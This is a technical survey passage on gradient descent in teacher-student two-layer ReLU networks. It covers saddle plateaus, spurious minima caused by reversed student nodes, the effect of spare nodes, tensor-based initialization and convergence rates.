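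Even a student node that starts exactly in the direction of v₁ turns away from it. When v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the pull on such a node is πv₁ + (π/2)v₂, and the second term turns it towards v₂. Tian saw this in simulations that started each student node at length 0.001 in its teacher node's direction. The nodes first gained a component along the other teacher vector and later lost it.

Once both nodes lie along the bisector, their lengths r₁ and r₂ obey

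dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = ½(R₊ − r₁ − r₂)

The total length approaches R₊ like 1 − e^(−t), and the difference between the lengths stays constant. Nodes that start small therefore both approach the saddle where each has length R₊/2, or 0.755 at a right angle. Li and colleagues prove that, for small enough random Gaussian starts, the trajectory gets arbitrarily close to this saddle in a time independent of d, with a failure probability exponentially small in d.

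For perpendicular teacher nodes, the loss falls from 0.659 to about 0.090 by t = 3, close to the saddle's 0.089. Most of the loss is gone by then, although the student has not fit the two teacher nodes separately.

This is the plateau known from statistical physics, which Saad and Solla had described for a different activation function. Tian notes that they analysed only the neighbourhoods of the saddle and the solution. Tian's theorem covers the whole path for ReLU nodes, but only from starting weights that are symmetric with respect to the teacher. With two perpendicular teacher nodes, these weights are w₁ = xv₁ + yv₂ and w₂ = yv₁ + xv₂. The student reaches the teacher if x is even slightly larger than y, but ends at the saddle if x = y. Choosing such weights requires knowing the teacher, whereas Li and colleagues start from random weights.

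### Why correlation alone never separates the nodes

Many analyses of feature learning simplify the loss by keeping only the terms that pair a student node with the teacher:

L_corr = −E[f(x) σ(w₁·x)] − E[f(x) σ(w₂·x)]

This approximation is accurate while the weights are small, because the discarded terms are quadratic in the weights. But L_corr is a sum of two separate, identical problems, one for each student node. Under L_corr, the same weights are therefore best for both nodes, and neither node's position affects the other's.

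The best direction for a student node of length one is the bisector m of the two teacher nodes. When the teacher nodes are at a right angle, the student node's average product with the teacher is 0.755 if it points along m and 0.659 if it points along either teacher node. Li and colleagues prove that the bisector is the unique optimum for unit-length student nodes at all angles up to about 127.5 degrees. With any number of teacher nodes at equal angles of at most 90 degrees to each other, and any number of unit-length student nodes, the unique optimum is for every student node to point in the average direction of the teacher nodes.

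The discarded term, which pairs the student nodes with each other, drives them apart. A student with a single node would settle at 1.51m, where moving the node sideways along s raises the loss with curvature 0.20. When two nodes split this length between them, the loss rises with curvature 0.40 if both move the same way along s, but falls with curvature 0.60 if they move in opposite ways. Opposite moves leave w₁ + w₂ unchanged, so they don't raise the loss at degree one of the Hermite expansion, and at degree two they supply the spread along s that the teacher has and the collapsed student lacks.

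### How long the split takes

Gradient flow converges to the teacher from almost every starting point, of any size. The loss never rises, so the weights stay bounded, and for this loss every bounded trajectory converges to a single point. The set of starting points that lead to strict saddles has probability zero. The difficult case is when one student weight shrinks to zero, because the gradient is discontinuous there and the standard theorems about saddles do not apply. Li and colleagues rescale time to remove the discontinuity and show that the starting points of these trajectories also have probability zero. Every remaining stationary point is a global minimum.

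This theorem does not bound the convergence time. A trajectory that passes very close to a saddle can stay near it for a very long time, and small random initializations lead straight to one.

The duration depends on the gap between the nodes along the splitting direction, D = (w₁ − w₂)·s. When both nodes have length r and lie close to the bisector, a linear approximation gives

dD/dt = (2 sin(α/2)/(πr)) D

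At the saddle r is R₊/2, and the gap grows like e^(μt) with μ = 4 sin(α/2)/(πR₊). For a right angle this rate is 0.60. The gap grows faster before the nodes reach the saddle, since r is smaller then. As r itself increases at a speed of about R₊/2 early on, D grows in proportion to r^μ. A gap that starts at D₀, with nodes of length r₀, has therefore become roughly D₀/r₀^μ by the time the nodes are near the saddle, and from there it grows exponentially. It reaches a fixed size after a time of about

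T ≈ (1/μ) log(r₀^μ / D₀)

Li and colleagues prove this formula up to an error that does not depend on d, r₀ or D₀.

If the teacher nodes are perpendicular, d = 10,000 and the student nodes start with length 0.0001, the initial gap along s is typically about 10⁻⁶, which is √d times smaller than that length because the length is spread over all coordinates. Under the linear approximation, the gap reaches 0.1 at about t = 10. The loss reaches its plateau by t = 3, so the student stays there for about seven units of time. With a million dimensions and the same starting length, the gap starts ten times smaller and the split comes 3.9 units later.

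The delay depends on log d because a higher dimension makes the first trace of the split smaller, and exponential growth takes a time of order log d to make up for a factor of √d. If each starting coordinate has a fixed typical size instead, r₀ grows with √d. This offsets part of the delay, so the dependence becomes ½ log d for every angle α. In experiments with starting coordinates of size 0.0001, the fitted slopes against log d were 0.48 and 0.55. The time from the split to the final solution hardly changed with d.

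The nodes can also separate in the wrong direction. At the saddle, the d − 2 directions perpendicular to the teacher's plane are also unstable, each with half the growth rate of s, or 0.30 for a right angle. A random start puts about √d times as much of the gap between the nodes into these directions combined as into s. In the linear approximation, the part of the gap along s becomes the larger one only if the starting length is well below 1/√d. The theorem on the escape time requires essentially the same condition, with extra logarithmic factors. For longer starts, the linear estimate no longer rules out a detour towards the tilted saddles.

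Li and colleagues exclude these saddles when the two student nodes start on opposite sides of the bisector, i.e. when w₁·s and w₂·s have opposite signs. The teacher pushes the nodes apart directly along s, but in a perpendicular direction it can only amplify components the nodes already have. If a coordinate outside the plane starts within some factor of the one along s, it therefore stays within that factor, and the trajectory keeps a minimum distance from every tilted saddle. Half of all random starts satisfy the sign condition, though this minimum distance depends on the start.

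The bound on time also requires both nodes to start with a positive component along the bisector, which happens in a quarter of cases, so the theorem covers at most one random start in eight. The experiments used ordinary random starts and still followed the predicted law, which suggests that the conditions are needed more for the proof than for the law to hold. Proving a time bound for nearly all random starts is still an open problem, even for two nodes and unlimited data.

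## Six to twenty orthogonal ReLU neurons

Gradient flow learns a teacher with two perpendicular nodes from almost every starting point, but with six nodes it can converge to a network that doesn't match the teacher. Safran and Shamir studied teachers with k ReLU nodes and perpendicular weight vectors of length one. All output weights in the teacher and student equal one. They ran gradient descent on the population loss for Gaussian inputs. For each pair of teacher and student sizes, up to 20 student nodes, they started 1,000 runs from random weight vectors of length about one.

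For k up to five, every run seemed to reach the teacher. From six nodes on, some runs ended at a spurious local minimum:

| Teacher nodes | Stuck runs, student of equal size | Stuck runs, one spare node |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not run |

No run with two or more spare nodes got stuck.

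### Proving that a stuck run is at a minimum

A run that seems to have stopped might only be crawling past a saddle, as a two-node student does on its plateau. Safran and Shamir had no formula for the stationary points. Instead they proved, for each stopping point, that a true local minimum lies within a tiny distance of it:

1. Run gradient descent until the gradient for every node has length at most 10⁻⁹. Set aside the runs with a loss below 0.001, which have found the teacher. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01.
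2. At the stopping point, find an upper bound ε on the length of the whole gradient and a lower bound λ > 0 on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Find an upper bound B on the third derivative in every direction, valid throughout a small ball around the point.
3. By Taylor's theorem, a step of length t in any direction changes the loss by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. If ε is small enough, this is positive once t is slightly more than 2ε/λ. The loss is therefore higher on a small sphere than at its centre. The lowest point of the closed ball cannot lie on the sphere, so it lies inside and is a local minimum.
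4. Bound how much the loss can vary within the ball. If the loss at the centre exceeds this amount, the minimum has a positive loss and is spurious.

A proof cannot rely on rounded numbers, so Safran and Shamir used a symbolic package to compute the bounds with guaranteed precision. The hardest part was bounding the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They diagonalised the Hessian in ordinary rounded arithmetic, then rigorously bounded how far the result could be from the true matrix. The error in each eigenvalue is at most that bound. For the six-node students that got stuck, the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.0047, and a minimum with loss at least 0.025 lies within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the stopping point.

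The result extends to almost all random teachers in high dimension. Extra input dimensions change little, because the teacher ignores them. When the student's weights are padded with zeros, the gradient norm stays the same and the Hessian gains one identical block for each new dimension, so checking a single extra dimension is enough. If the k teacher vectors are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution in high dimension, they are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. After a rotation and a rescaling, they therefore differ only slightly from the orthogonal teacher, which changes the loss by a small amount everywhere in the ball. If that change is small enough compared with the gap between the loss on the sphere and the loss at the centre, the ball still contains a local minimum. For fixed k, the probability that this fails is exponentially small in the dimension.

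### One node points the wrong way

Three of the 1,000 six-node runs got stuck, all at the same point up to a renumbering of the nodes. The rows below are the student's nodes, and the columns give their components along the teacher's vectors:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| w₂ | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
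| w₃ | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| w₄ | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| w₅ | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
| w₆ | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 |

Five of the six student nodes are each within 18 degrees of a different teacher node, and all five lean towards the remaining teacher node, v₁. The sixth student node points away from v₁, at an angle of 140 degrees.

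An identity explains why this arrangement holds together. A ReLU is the sum of an even part and a linear part, σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z. Reversing a node's weights leaves the even part alone and changes only the linear part, so σ(−v·x) = σ(v·x) − v·x. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, use this identity to split the loss exactly. When all output weights are one, the split reads

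L = L_even + ⅛ |Σwᵢ − Σvⱼ|²

where L_even is the loss of the same two networks with the activation ½|z|. A student node has the same even part whether it points along its teacher node or directly against it. The second term penalises a reversed node, but it depends only on the sum of the student's weight vectors, and the other nodes can correct the sum.

In the six-node minimum, the student's vectors add up to 0.94 along v₁ and 1.01 along each other direction, close to the teacher's sum of exactly 1 along each. The second term contributes only about 0.0005 to the loss of 0.025. The rest comes from the even part, because repairing the sum required moving the nodes away from their ideal directions.

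The stuck student's loss is still low, about one fortieth of the 1.02 that the best constant prediction gets. The student has also found the right subspace, though it has not recovered the teacher's individual nodes. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, every student node that contributes to the output lies in the span of the teacher's vectors.

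### Why six is the first size

A reversed node leaves a gap of about 2v₁ in the sum. If the other k − 1 nodes share the gap, each has to lean by only about 2/k. The loss from each lean grows with its square, so the total loss from compensating for a reversed node is of order k · (1/k²) = 1/k, which shrinks as the network grows.

Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, made this precise by using symmetry. Swapping w₂ with w₃ and v₂ with v₃ leaves the table above unchanged. The same holds for any two of the last five nodes, so the table contains only five different numbers. For any k, a stationary point with this symmetry solves five equations in five unknowns. The size k appears in these equations as an ordinary number, so it can take fractional values.

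Arjevani and Field followed the solution as k varies and found that it is a saddle at k = 3 and becomes a minimum at k ≈ 5.71. Safran and Shamir first saw runs get stuck at k = 6, the next whole number.

For large k, the lean is 2/k and the loss is (½ − 2/π²)/k, about 0.30/k, both to leading order. This approximation of the loss is poor for small networks. At k = 6 it gives 0.050, twice the true loss. Arjevani and Field also prove that such minima exist for every k ≥ 9, which together with the computer-assisted proof for k from 6 to 20 covers every k ≥ 6.

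The analysis is also relevant to a popular explanation of why training works, which is that stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat minima and that flat minima are good. In this problem, the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the spurious minima and at the global minimum agree up to terms of order 1/√k, so local curvature does not distinguish them in a large network.

### Families with discrete loss values

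More than one node can be reversed. Arjevani and Field describe minima with two and three reversed nodes, whose losses are two and three times 0.30/k to leading order. For each of the k! copies of the solution, they count k minima with one reversed node, k(k − 1)/2 with two, and so on. With 20 nodes, there are 190 minima with two reversed nodes per copy.

There are also minima in which all or nearly all nodes are reversed. As k grows, their loss tends to ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18. Gradient descent from standard random weights does not seem to find them, and Arjevani and Field leave the reason open.

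Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted where runs end by the number of reversed nodes. They simulated training with differential equations for the overlaps between weight vectors, as Saad and Solla did. Assuming that all reversed nodes are alike and all others are alike, the stationary points of an equal-width student solve eleven equations. The solutions predict a ladder of separate loss values, and the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs pile up at these values. For a teacher with 17 nodes, the runs ended as follows:

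| Reversed nodes | 17 student nodes | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher found) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The equal-width column looks almost as if the nodes had flipped independently of one another. If each of 17 nodes flipped with probability 0.113, the column would be 13%, 28%, 29%, 18% and 8% for zero to four flipped nodes. The same calculation on Safran and Shamir's failure rates gives a probability per node of about 0.05% at six nodes, 4% at ten and 13% at twenty. Larger students fail more often because they have more nodes and each node is more likely to fail.

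Changes to the training method make little difference at equal width. When the output weights were also trained, 13.24% of runs reached the teacher, compared with 13.25% when they were fixed. Online SGD with a small enough learning rate follows the same equations in high dimension, so it encounters the same minima.

The activation function matters more. Huang and colleagues also found reversed nodes with a leaky ReLU, but none in a few runs with a sigmoidal activation. The split into even and linear parts suggests this is because the sigmoidal function they used is odd. It has no even part, so a reversed node computes exactly the negative of what it should.

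### What spare nodes change

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain why a single extra node can let a student network escape a local minimum. Replacing a node with weights w by two nodes with weights ½w leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the two weights are then changed to ½w + u and ½w − u. For most inputs the two changes cancel, but where w·x is close to zero they do not, and the pair's output rises slightly because the ReLU is convex. If the student's output was too low there, on a suitably weighted average, the loss falls, so the minimum has become a saddle. The same perturbation separates two collapsed nodes in the two-node problem.

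Their theorem covers every non-global minimum of the equal-width loss if the lengths of the student's weight vectors satisfy a certain condition. They checked this condition numerically.

The wider student can still have minima that do not come from splitting a node. Safran and Shamir had found one with eight teacher nodes and nine student nodes. Seven student nodes are close to their teachers, and the other two together take the place of the reversed node, with components of −0.19 and −0.49 along the eighth teacher vector.

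Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out how many spare nodes each family needs:

- The minimum with all nodes reversed, which is the most symmetric, becomes a saddle with one spare node.
- The minimum with one reversed node survives one spare node when the teacher has at least eight nodes. It becomes a saddle with two, and the loss then falls in at least k − 2 independent directions.
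- Minima with two or more reversed nodes are less symmetric still and may need more than two spare nodes.

Adding spare nodes changes the loss at these stuck points only slightly, but it creates a path from them along which the loss decreases. With one reversed node, the loss at the stuck point is 0.297/k with no spare node and 0.267/k with one or two.

Huang and colleagues found no stable solution with one reversed node and one spare node for 17 teacher nodes, and none of their 10,000 runs ended at one. However, Arjevani and Field's theorem and the explicit nine-node example both support the existence of such a minimum. The findings are compatible if gradient descent reaches the minimum from very few starting points. Its smallest Hessian eigenvalue is only about 0.004 for large k, and Arjevani and Field expect the basin of attraction to shrink quickly as a minimum nears becoming a saddle.

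The 2026 simulations also qualify the finding that two spare nodes are always enough. With 17 teacher nodes and 19 student nodes, 36 of 10,000 runs ended with two or three reversed nodes. (Another table in the same paper gives plain gradient descent a 77.5% success rate at this size instead of 99.63%, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.) With one spare node, Huang and colleagues count more failures than Safran and Shamir did (36.9% against 20.9% for 17 teacher nodes). Part of the gap may be because Safran and Shamir counted only endpoints they had proved to be near a minimum.

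Spare nodes also change the loss landscape around the solutions. At equal width, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, where Safran and colleagues prove that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09. With one spare node, two student nodes can share a teacher node as αv and (1 − α)v for any α between 0 and 1, so the solutions form continuous sets. Every neighbourhood of a solution in which all student weights are non-zero then contains points with negative curvature. Wider students reach the teacher more often, but the standard convergence proofs no longer apply to them because those proofs rely on strong convexity. The next section covers theorems that avoid this problem.

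### Adding a linear term

If a reversed node is wrong only by a linear function, a linear term can correct it. Zimmermann and colleagues add a learned term b·x, a skip connection from the input to the output, to both the student and the teacher. The best b always cancels the mismatch in the linear part, leaving only L_even. A student with a reversed node can then fit the teacher exactly, and nothing holds the other nodes in their tilted positions. With a skip connection, recovery means finding each teacher vector up to its sign.

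Their main theorem, verified in the proof checker Lean, applies to teachers whose output weights are positive and whose vectors all lie in one plane, for inputs of any dimension. If the student has at least as many nodes as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss.

Without the skip connection, no number of spare nodes removes every spurious local minimum for every teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a teacher with three nodes, positive output weights and two-dimensional inputs for which every student with at least three nodes has a spurious local minimum. The existence of such a minimum does not determine how often training ends there, and random starts may well avoid it.

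The theorem applies only in the plane, but six orthogonal teacher nodes span six dimensions, so it does not show that a linear term removes all the spurious minima in Safran and Shamir's problem. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, a 2021 result by Zhou and colleagues covers teachers in any number of dimensions, but gradient descent must start from a sufficiently small loss and the teacher vectors must be well separated.

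### Between two nodes and six

With two student nodes, only one node can compensate if the other is reversed. If w₁ points along −v₁, w₂ would have to move from v₂ to about v₂ + 2v₁ to restore the sum of the weights, and it would no longer resemble v₂. With six nodes, the other five share the correction, and each remains recognisably close to its own teacher.

There is good but incomplete evidence that equal-width students have no spurious minima for three, four or five orthogonal teacher nodes. The point with one reversed node is still a saddle at these sizes, and none of Safran and Shamir's runs got stuck. But there could still be a minimum of some other shape that random starts rarely reach. Li and colleagues' proof for two nodes works through every arrangement of the student's vectors, and the number of arrangements grows with each additional node.

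A proof for three nodes would also have to use the fact that the teacher's vectors are perpendicular, or at least not confined to a plane, because Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a three-node teacher that gives an equal-width student a spurious minimum. Six is the smallest width at which anyone has found spurious minima for orthogonal teachers with equal output weights, but other teachers can produce them at smaller widths.

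## Many ReLU neurons: good starting points and spare student nodes

When the teacher has six or more orthogonal nodes, gradient descent on a student of equal width can stop at a spurious minimum. Two ways to avoid this are to start so close to the teacher that no such minimum is nearby and to give the student more nodes than the teacher. Both keep the squared loss and ReLU-type nodes, though some proofs replace the ReLU with |z| for convenience.

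### The bowl around the teacher

At equal width the loss is a bowl near the teacher. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, proved this for linearly independent teacher vectors, Gaussian inputs and most common activations, including the ReLU. To see why, move each student node a small way from its teacher, from vⱼ to vⱼ + uⱼ. If all output weights are one, the loss is, to leading order,

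½ E[ ( Σ σ′(vⱼ·x) (uⱼ·x) )² ]

This average of squares is zero only if the sum vanishes for every input. For the ReLU, σ′(vⱼ·x) jumps from 0 to 1 where x crosses the hyperplane vⱼ·x = 0, so the sum jumps there by uⱼ·x. No other node switches there to cancel the jump, so uⱼ·x must be zero on the whole hyperplane, which means uⱼ = cⱼvⱼ for some number cⱼ. The sum is then Σ cⱼσ(vⱼ·x), which has a kink at the jth hyperplane unless cⱼ = 0. Since the sum must vanish everywhere, every cⱼ is zero, so every small move raises the loss.

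The argument fails for σ(z) = z² because rotating two perpendicular teacher nodes in their plane (u₁ = v₂ and u₂ = −v₁) makes the sum zero.

Inside the bowl, gradient descent converges at a linear rate. Zhong and colleagues proved this only for smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, and their algorithm draws fresh examples at every step. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to the ReLU and to a single data set that gradient descent reuses. If the K teacher vectors are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), the theorem requires gradient descent to start within a distance of order 1/K² of the teacher, and the bound on the number of examples grows like K¹⁰d, up to logarithms. For six nodes, K¹⁰ is already 60 million, so the theorem is much more informative about how the bound grows with the dimension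 d than about how many examples are needed.

### Where the starting point comes from

Zhong and colleagues find the starting point with a different algorithm, which averages the product of the labels and Hermite polynomials of the input. This gives the tables of products that appear in the Hermite form of the loss. At degree two, for example, E[y(xxᵀ − I)] is a weighted sum of the matrices vⱼvⱼᵀ. This matrix determines the subspace spanned by the teacher's vectors but usually does not determine the vectors themselves. A table with three or more indices, called a tensor, does.

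The ReLU's degree-three coefficient is zero, so the method uses degree four and multiplies the degree-four table by a random vector to reduce it to three indices. Estimating a full d × d × d table would take about d³ examples, so the algorithm first uses the degree-two matrix to find the k-dimensional subspace, then estimates only a k × k × k table inside it. The number of examples needed then grows linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors.

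The tensor method distinguishes the teacher's nodes from one another before gradient descent begins, which is the step where ordinary training gets stuck. Gradient descent then refines the estimate. To reach accuracy ε, the tensor method alone needs about 1/ε² examples, while the two methods together need a number proportional to log(1/ε) when the activation is smooth.

Zhong and colleagues compared three initializations in an experiment with five squared-ReLU nodes in ten dimensions. Gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor initialization. It also converged from random hidden weights when the output weights were set to the teacher's. When both layers were initialized randomly, it failed to converge however long it ran.

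*Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Li and Yuan, 2017) gets a good starting point by restricting the teacher. Its networks have d inputs and d nodes, and node i computes σ((eᵢ + wᵢ)·x), where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate axis. For both the teacher and the starting student, the matrix of the wᵢ must have a spectral norm (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector) below a small constant. Node i's weight vector is then close to eᵢ in both networks, so student node i starts nearer to teacher node i than to any other teacher node.

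Even so, the gradient can point away from the teacher at first. Perpendicular ReLU nodes interact, so if the student's nodes are too short in total, each of them gets a push to lengthen, whether or not its own length is right. At a random start the total shortfall can be of order √d. SGD first shrinks this shortfall by a constant factor per step, while the distance to the teacher may grow. Once the shortfall is below 0.1, Li and Yuan prove that

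−∇L · (W* − W) ≥ 0.03 |W* − W|²

where W and W* hold the student's and the teacher's weights. From then on each step makes progress towards the teacher on average, and after T steps the expected squared distance is at most of order d³ log T / T. The result says nothing about a teacher whose nodes point in unknown directions.

Random noise can also help gradient descent find a good starting point. Akiyama and Suzuki (2022), in *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings*, train a student of the same width as the teacher in two phases. In the first, each gradient step adds Gaussian noise to the weights so they can escape poor minima, while a penalty on the squared weights (weight decay) keeps them bounded. This phase ends with a student node fairly close to each teacher node. The second phase drops the noise and the penalty, fixes the output weights at ±1, and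 runs plain gradient descent inside the bowl.

Akiyama and Suzuki assume that the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the teacher's vectors are linearly independent, and they allow noisy labels. They describe the running time as polynomial. They also show that in high dimensions the error of any kernel method, meaning a linear model on features chosen in advance, falls at a rate close to 1/√n in the number n of examples. The student's error falls faster. In 2021 they had recovered the teacher without noise, but only for orthogonal teachers and with a student exponentially wide in the dimension and the sample size.

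### One spare node flattens the bowl

There is no such bowl when the student has more nodes than the teacher. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) illustrates this with one teacher node and two student nodes. The example uses the activation |z|, and the ReLU behaves the same way. Suppose the teacher vector v has length one and the student nodes are at ½v + sp and ½v − sp, where p is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Each student node then makes an angle δ ≈ 2s with v when s is small.

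For inputs that activate both student nodes, their outputs add up to exactly v·x. The student is wrong only in thin wedges of width about δ around the hyperplane v·x = 0, where just one student node is active. Outputs there are of order δ, so the squared error is of order δ² on a fraction of order δ of the inputs, which gives a loss of order δ³. With the constant worked out, the loss is δ³/(6π). A single student node of length one at the same angle has a loss of about δ²/4. At an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the pair's loss is 0.00005 and the single node's is 0.0024.

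The pair's loss is smaller, but it is also flatter, and gradient descent moves at a speed set by the slope. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, analyse this motion. Near the solution, gradient flow gives

ds/dt = −(2/π) s²

so s shrinks like π/(2t) and the loss like π²/(6t³). With one student node the loss shrinks like e^(−t). To bring the loss down to 10⁻⁹, a single node needs about 20 units of time and the pair needs about 1,200.

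Recovery is even slower, with the angle to the teacher shrinking as about π/t. It takes about 300 units of time to fall to 0.01 radians, when the loss is already 5 × 10⁻⁸. A wide student can therefore have a negligible prediction error while its nodes still differ noticeably from the teacher's.

The theorem covers any student with at least two nodes, output weights of one and a small random start. Gradient descent brings the population loss to zero at least as fast as 1/T³, and gradient flow is generally no faster. The loss falls exponentially if the student nodes all lie exactly along v or are all identical, but a random start has probability zero of meeting either condition. For all other starts, Xu and Du track the parts of the student vectors perpendicular to v. The sum of the distances between these parts cannot shrink faster than 1/t, and the loss is at least of the order of that sum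 cubed.

The proof requires starting weights of length below about n^(−4226), where n is the number of student nodes. For n = 2 that is around 10⁻¹²⁷², far below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. The paper's simulations started from weights of standard deviation 0.1 and slowed down in the same way for every n above one, so the condition probably comes from the proof technique.

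### From the size of the gradient to the rate

Several convergence rates follow from an inequality of the form |∇L| ≥ cLᵅ near the solution. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate |∇L|², so dL/dt ≤ −c²L²ᵅ. If α = 1/2, as in a quadratic bowl, the loss decays at least exponentially fast. If α = 2/3, it falls at least as fast as 1/t³, and if α = 1, at least as fast as 1/t.

One can prove such an inequality by picking a student W* with zero loss and showing that ∇L · (W − W*) is at least L. Then |∇L| is at least L divided by the distance |W − W*|. Zhou and colleagues allow any zero-loss W*, even one far from W, and get α = 1. Xu and Du pick a W* close to the current student by giving every node a share of v in proportion to its current length along v. The distance is then at most of order L^(1/3), which gives α = 2/3.

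The better exponent also limits how far the nodes travel. With a gradient of order 1/t², the total distance they travel after any given time is finite, which keeps them away from zero, where the gradient of a ReLU network is discontinuous. With a gradient of order 1/t, the bound on that distance would be infinite.

### Why a low loss puts a student node near every teacher node

With several teacher nodes, spare student nodes could fit the labels together without any of them matching a teacher node. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can't happen once the loss is low enough. Their teacher is Σ|vⱼ·x| and their student is Σ|wᵢ||wᵢ·x|, so each output weight equals the length of its node's weight vector. They use |z| instead of ReLU because a ReLU student can have zero loss without finding the teacher's nodes. For example, three teacher vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to one another in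 a plane add up to zero, so a ReLU student with all three nodes reversed computes the same function. With |z|, reversing a node doesn't change its output.

Suppose no student node lies within an angle δ of the teacher vector v. The argument goes through a test function:

1. The teacher node |v·x| has a kink on the hyperplane v·x = 0. Take the slab of inputs with |v·x| ≤ τ. Inside it, let h(x) be |v·x| minus its average over the slab. Outside it, let h be zero.
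2. Any function that is linear across the slab has an average product of zero with h. A student node at an angle well above τ is linear on almost all of the slab, since its own kink cuts through at a slant and touches only a small part. The same holds for the other teacher nodes.
3. Only the kink of v is left, and nothing cancels it. The average product of the student's error with h is therefore about E[h²] in size.
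4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared error is at least about E[h²]. Since h is of order τ on a fraction τ of the inputs, this is of order τ³. With τ proportional to δ, the loss is at least of order δ³.

So if the loss is ε, some student node lies within an angle of order ε^(1/3) of each teacher node. The example with two student nodes has a loss of order δ³ when the angle is δ, so the exponent 1/3 cannot be improved.

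In the rest of the proof, Zhou and colleagues group the student nodes by their nearest teacher node and show that the weighted sum of each group must be close to its teacher vector. Together, these sums behave like a student with the same width as the teacher, for which the loss is bowl-shaped. Moving the nearby student nodes towards their shares of the teacher node, and the distant ones towards zero, then lowers the loss. So there is no stationary point with a positive loss below the threshold, and gradient descent reaches loss ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. The threshold depends on the teacher's nodes and the angles between them, but not on the student's width.

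To get below the threshold, Zhou and colleagues draw the students' directions at random and fit their lengths by least squares, which takes a number of student nodes exponential in d. If the algorithm estimates the teacher's subspace first, the number is exponential in the number of teacher nodes instead.

### Decreasing weight decay

Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, move to ordinary ReLU nodes and let output weights have either sign. Two student nodes with the same direction and opposite output weights can now cancel each other, so shrinking both equally does not reduce the squared loss.

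The reason is weight decay, which makes the two layers of each node equal in size, so the penalty becomes proportional to Σ|aᵢ||wᵢ|. Cancelling pairs raise this sum without improving the fit, so gradient descent shrinks them. With a fixed penalty coefficient λ, the student would keep a squared loss of order λ², so the algorithm halves λ after each round of gradient descent.

The full algorithm has three stages. It first subtracts the mean and the linear part from the labels. The student also has its own linear term, which compensates for reversed nodes.

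1. One large gradient step moves all hidden weights into the r-dimensional subspace of the teacher. This works because the first gradient is approximately the matrix Σbⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ applied to each student vector, so the matrix must have full rank r on that subspace.
2. A convex problem fits the output weights while the hidden weights stay fixed, and brings the loss below the threshold.
3. Gradient descent trains both layers with decreasing weight decay.

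In the limit, every student node either lines up with a teacher node (up to sign) or vanishes. The width has to be exponential in r so that the random directions in the subspace include one near each teacher node. This width does not grow as the target error ε shrinks, whereas a student whose hidden weights stop moving after the first stage needs about (1/ε)^(O(r)) nodes. The third stage alone works at any width from the teacher's upwards. Zhou and Ge use the convex second stage because nobody has proved that training both layers together converges between the early and final phases.

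### Orthonormal teachers from a random start

Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, analyze gradient descent from random weights through most of training. The teacher is Σaᵢ|vᵢ·x|, where the d vectors vᵢ are orthonormal and the coefficients aᵢ are positive, of order 1/d, and sum to one. The student's width is polynomial in d, and the algorithm stops updating a node once its weight vector grows beyond a fixed length.

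The loss is again a sum over Hermite degrees. The student first fits degrees zero and two, which only require its weight vectors to have the right average size and spread. After a long plateau, it fits degrees four and above, which only the teacher's vectors can fit.

Degrees four and above contribute only about Σaᵢ², or 1/d, to the loss. A kernel method with polynomially many examples cannot reach a loss of lower order than 1/d, while Li, Ma and Zhang prove that the trained network's loss is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q). But Q is below 1/100, so the factor d^Q is at most 1.15 even for d = 1,000,000. The theorem shows that the network does better than kernel methods as d grows, but it doesn't prove that the loss goes to zero or that the student recovers the nodes.

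### How student nodes share a teacher node

When several student nodes point in the same direction as one teacher node v, any division of its length among them gives zero loss. Small random starts lead to a roughly equal division. Once the student nodes point along v, they all lengthen at the same rate, which is half the difference between |v| and their total length. Their initial differences in length are tiny compared with this shared growth, which lets Xu and Du prove that each of n student nodes ends up with a length between |v|/(4n) and 4|v|/n.

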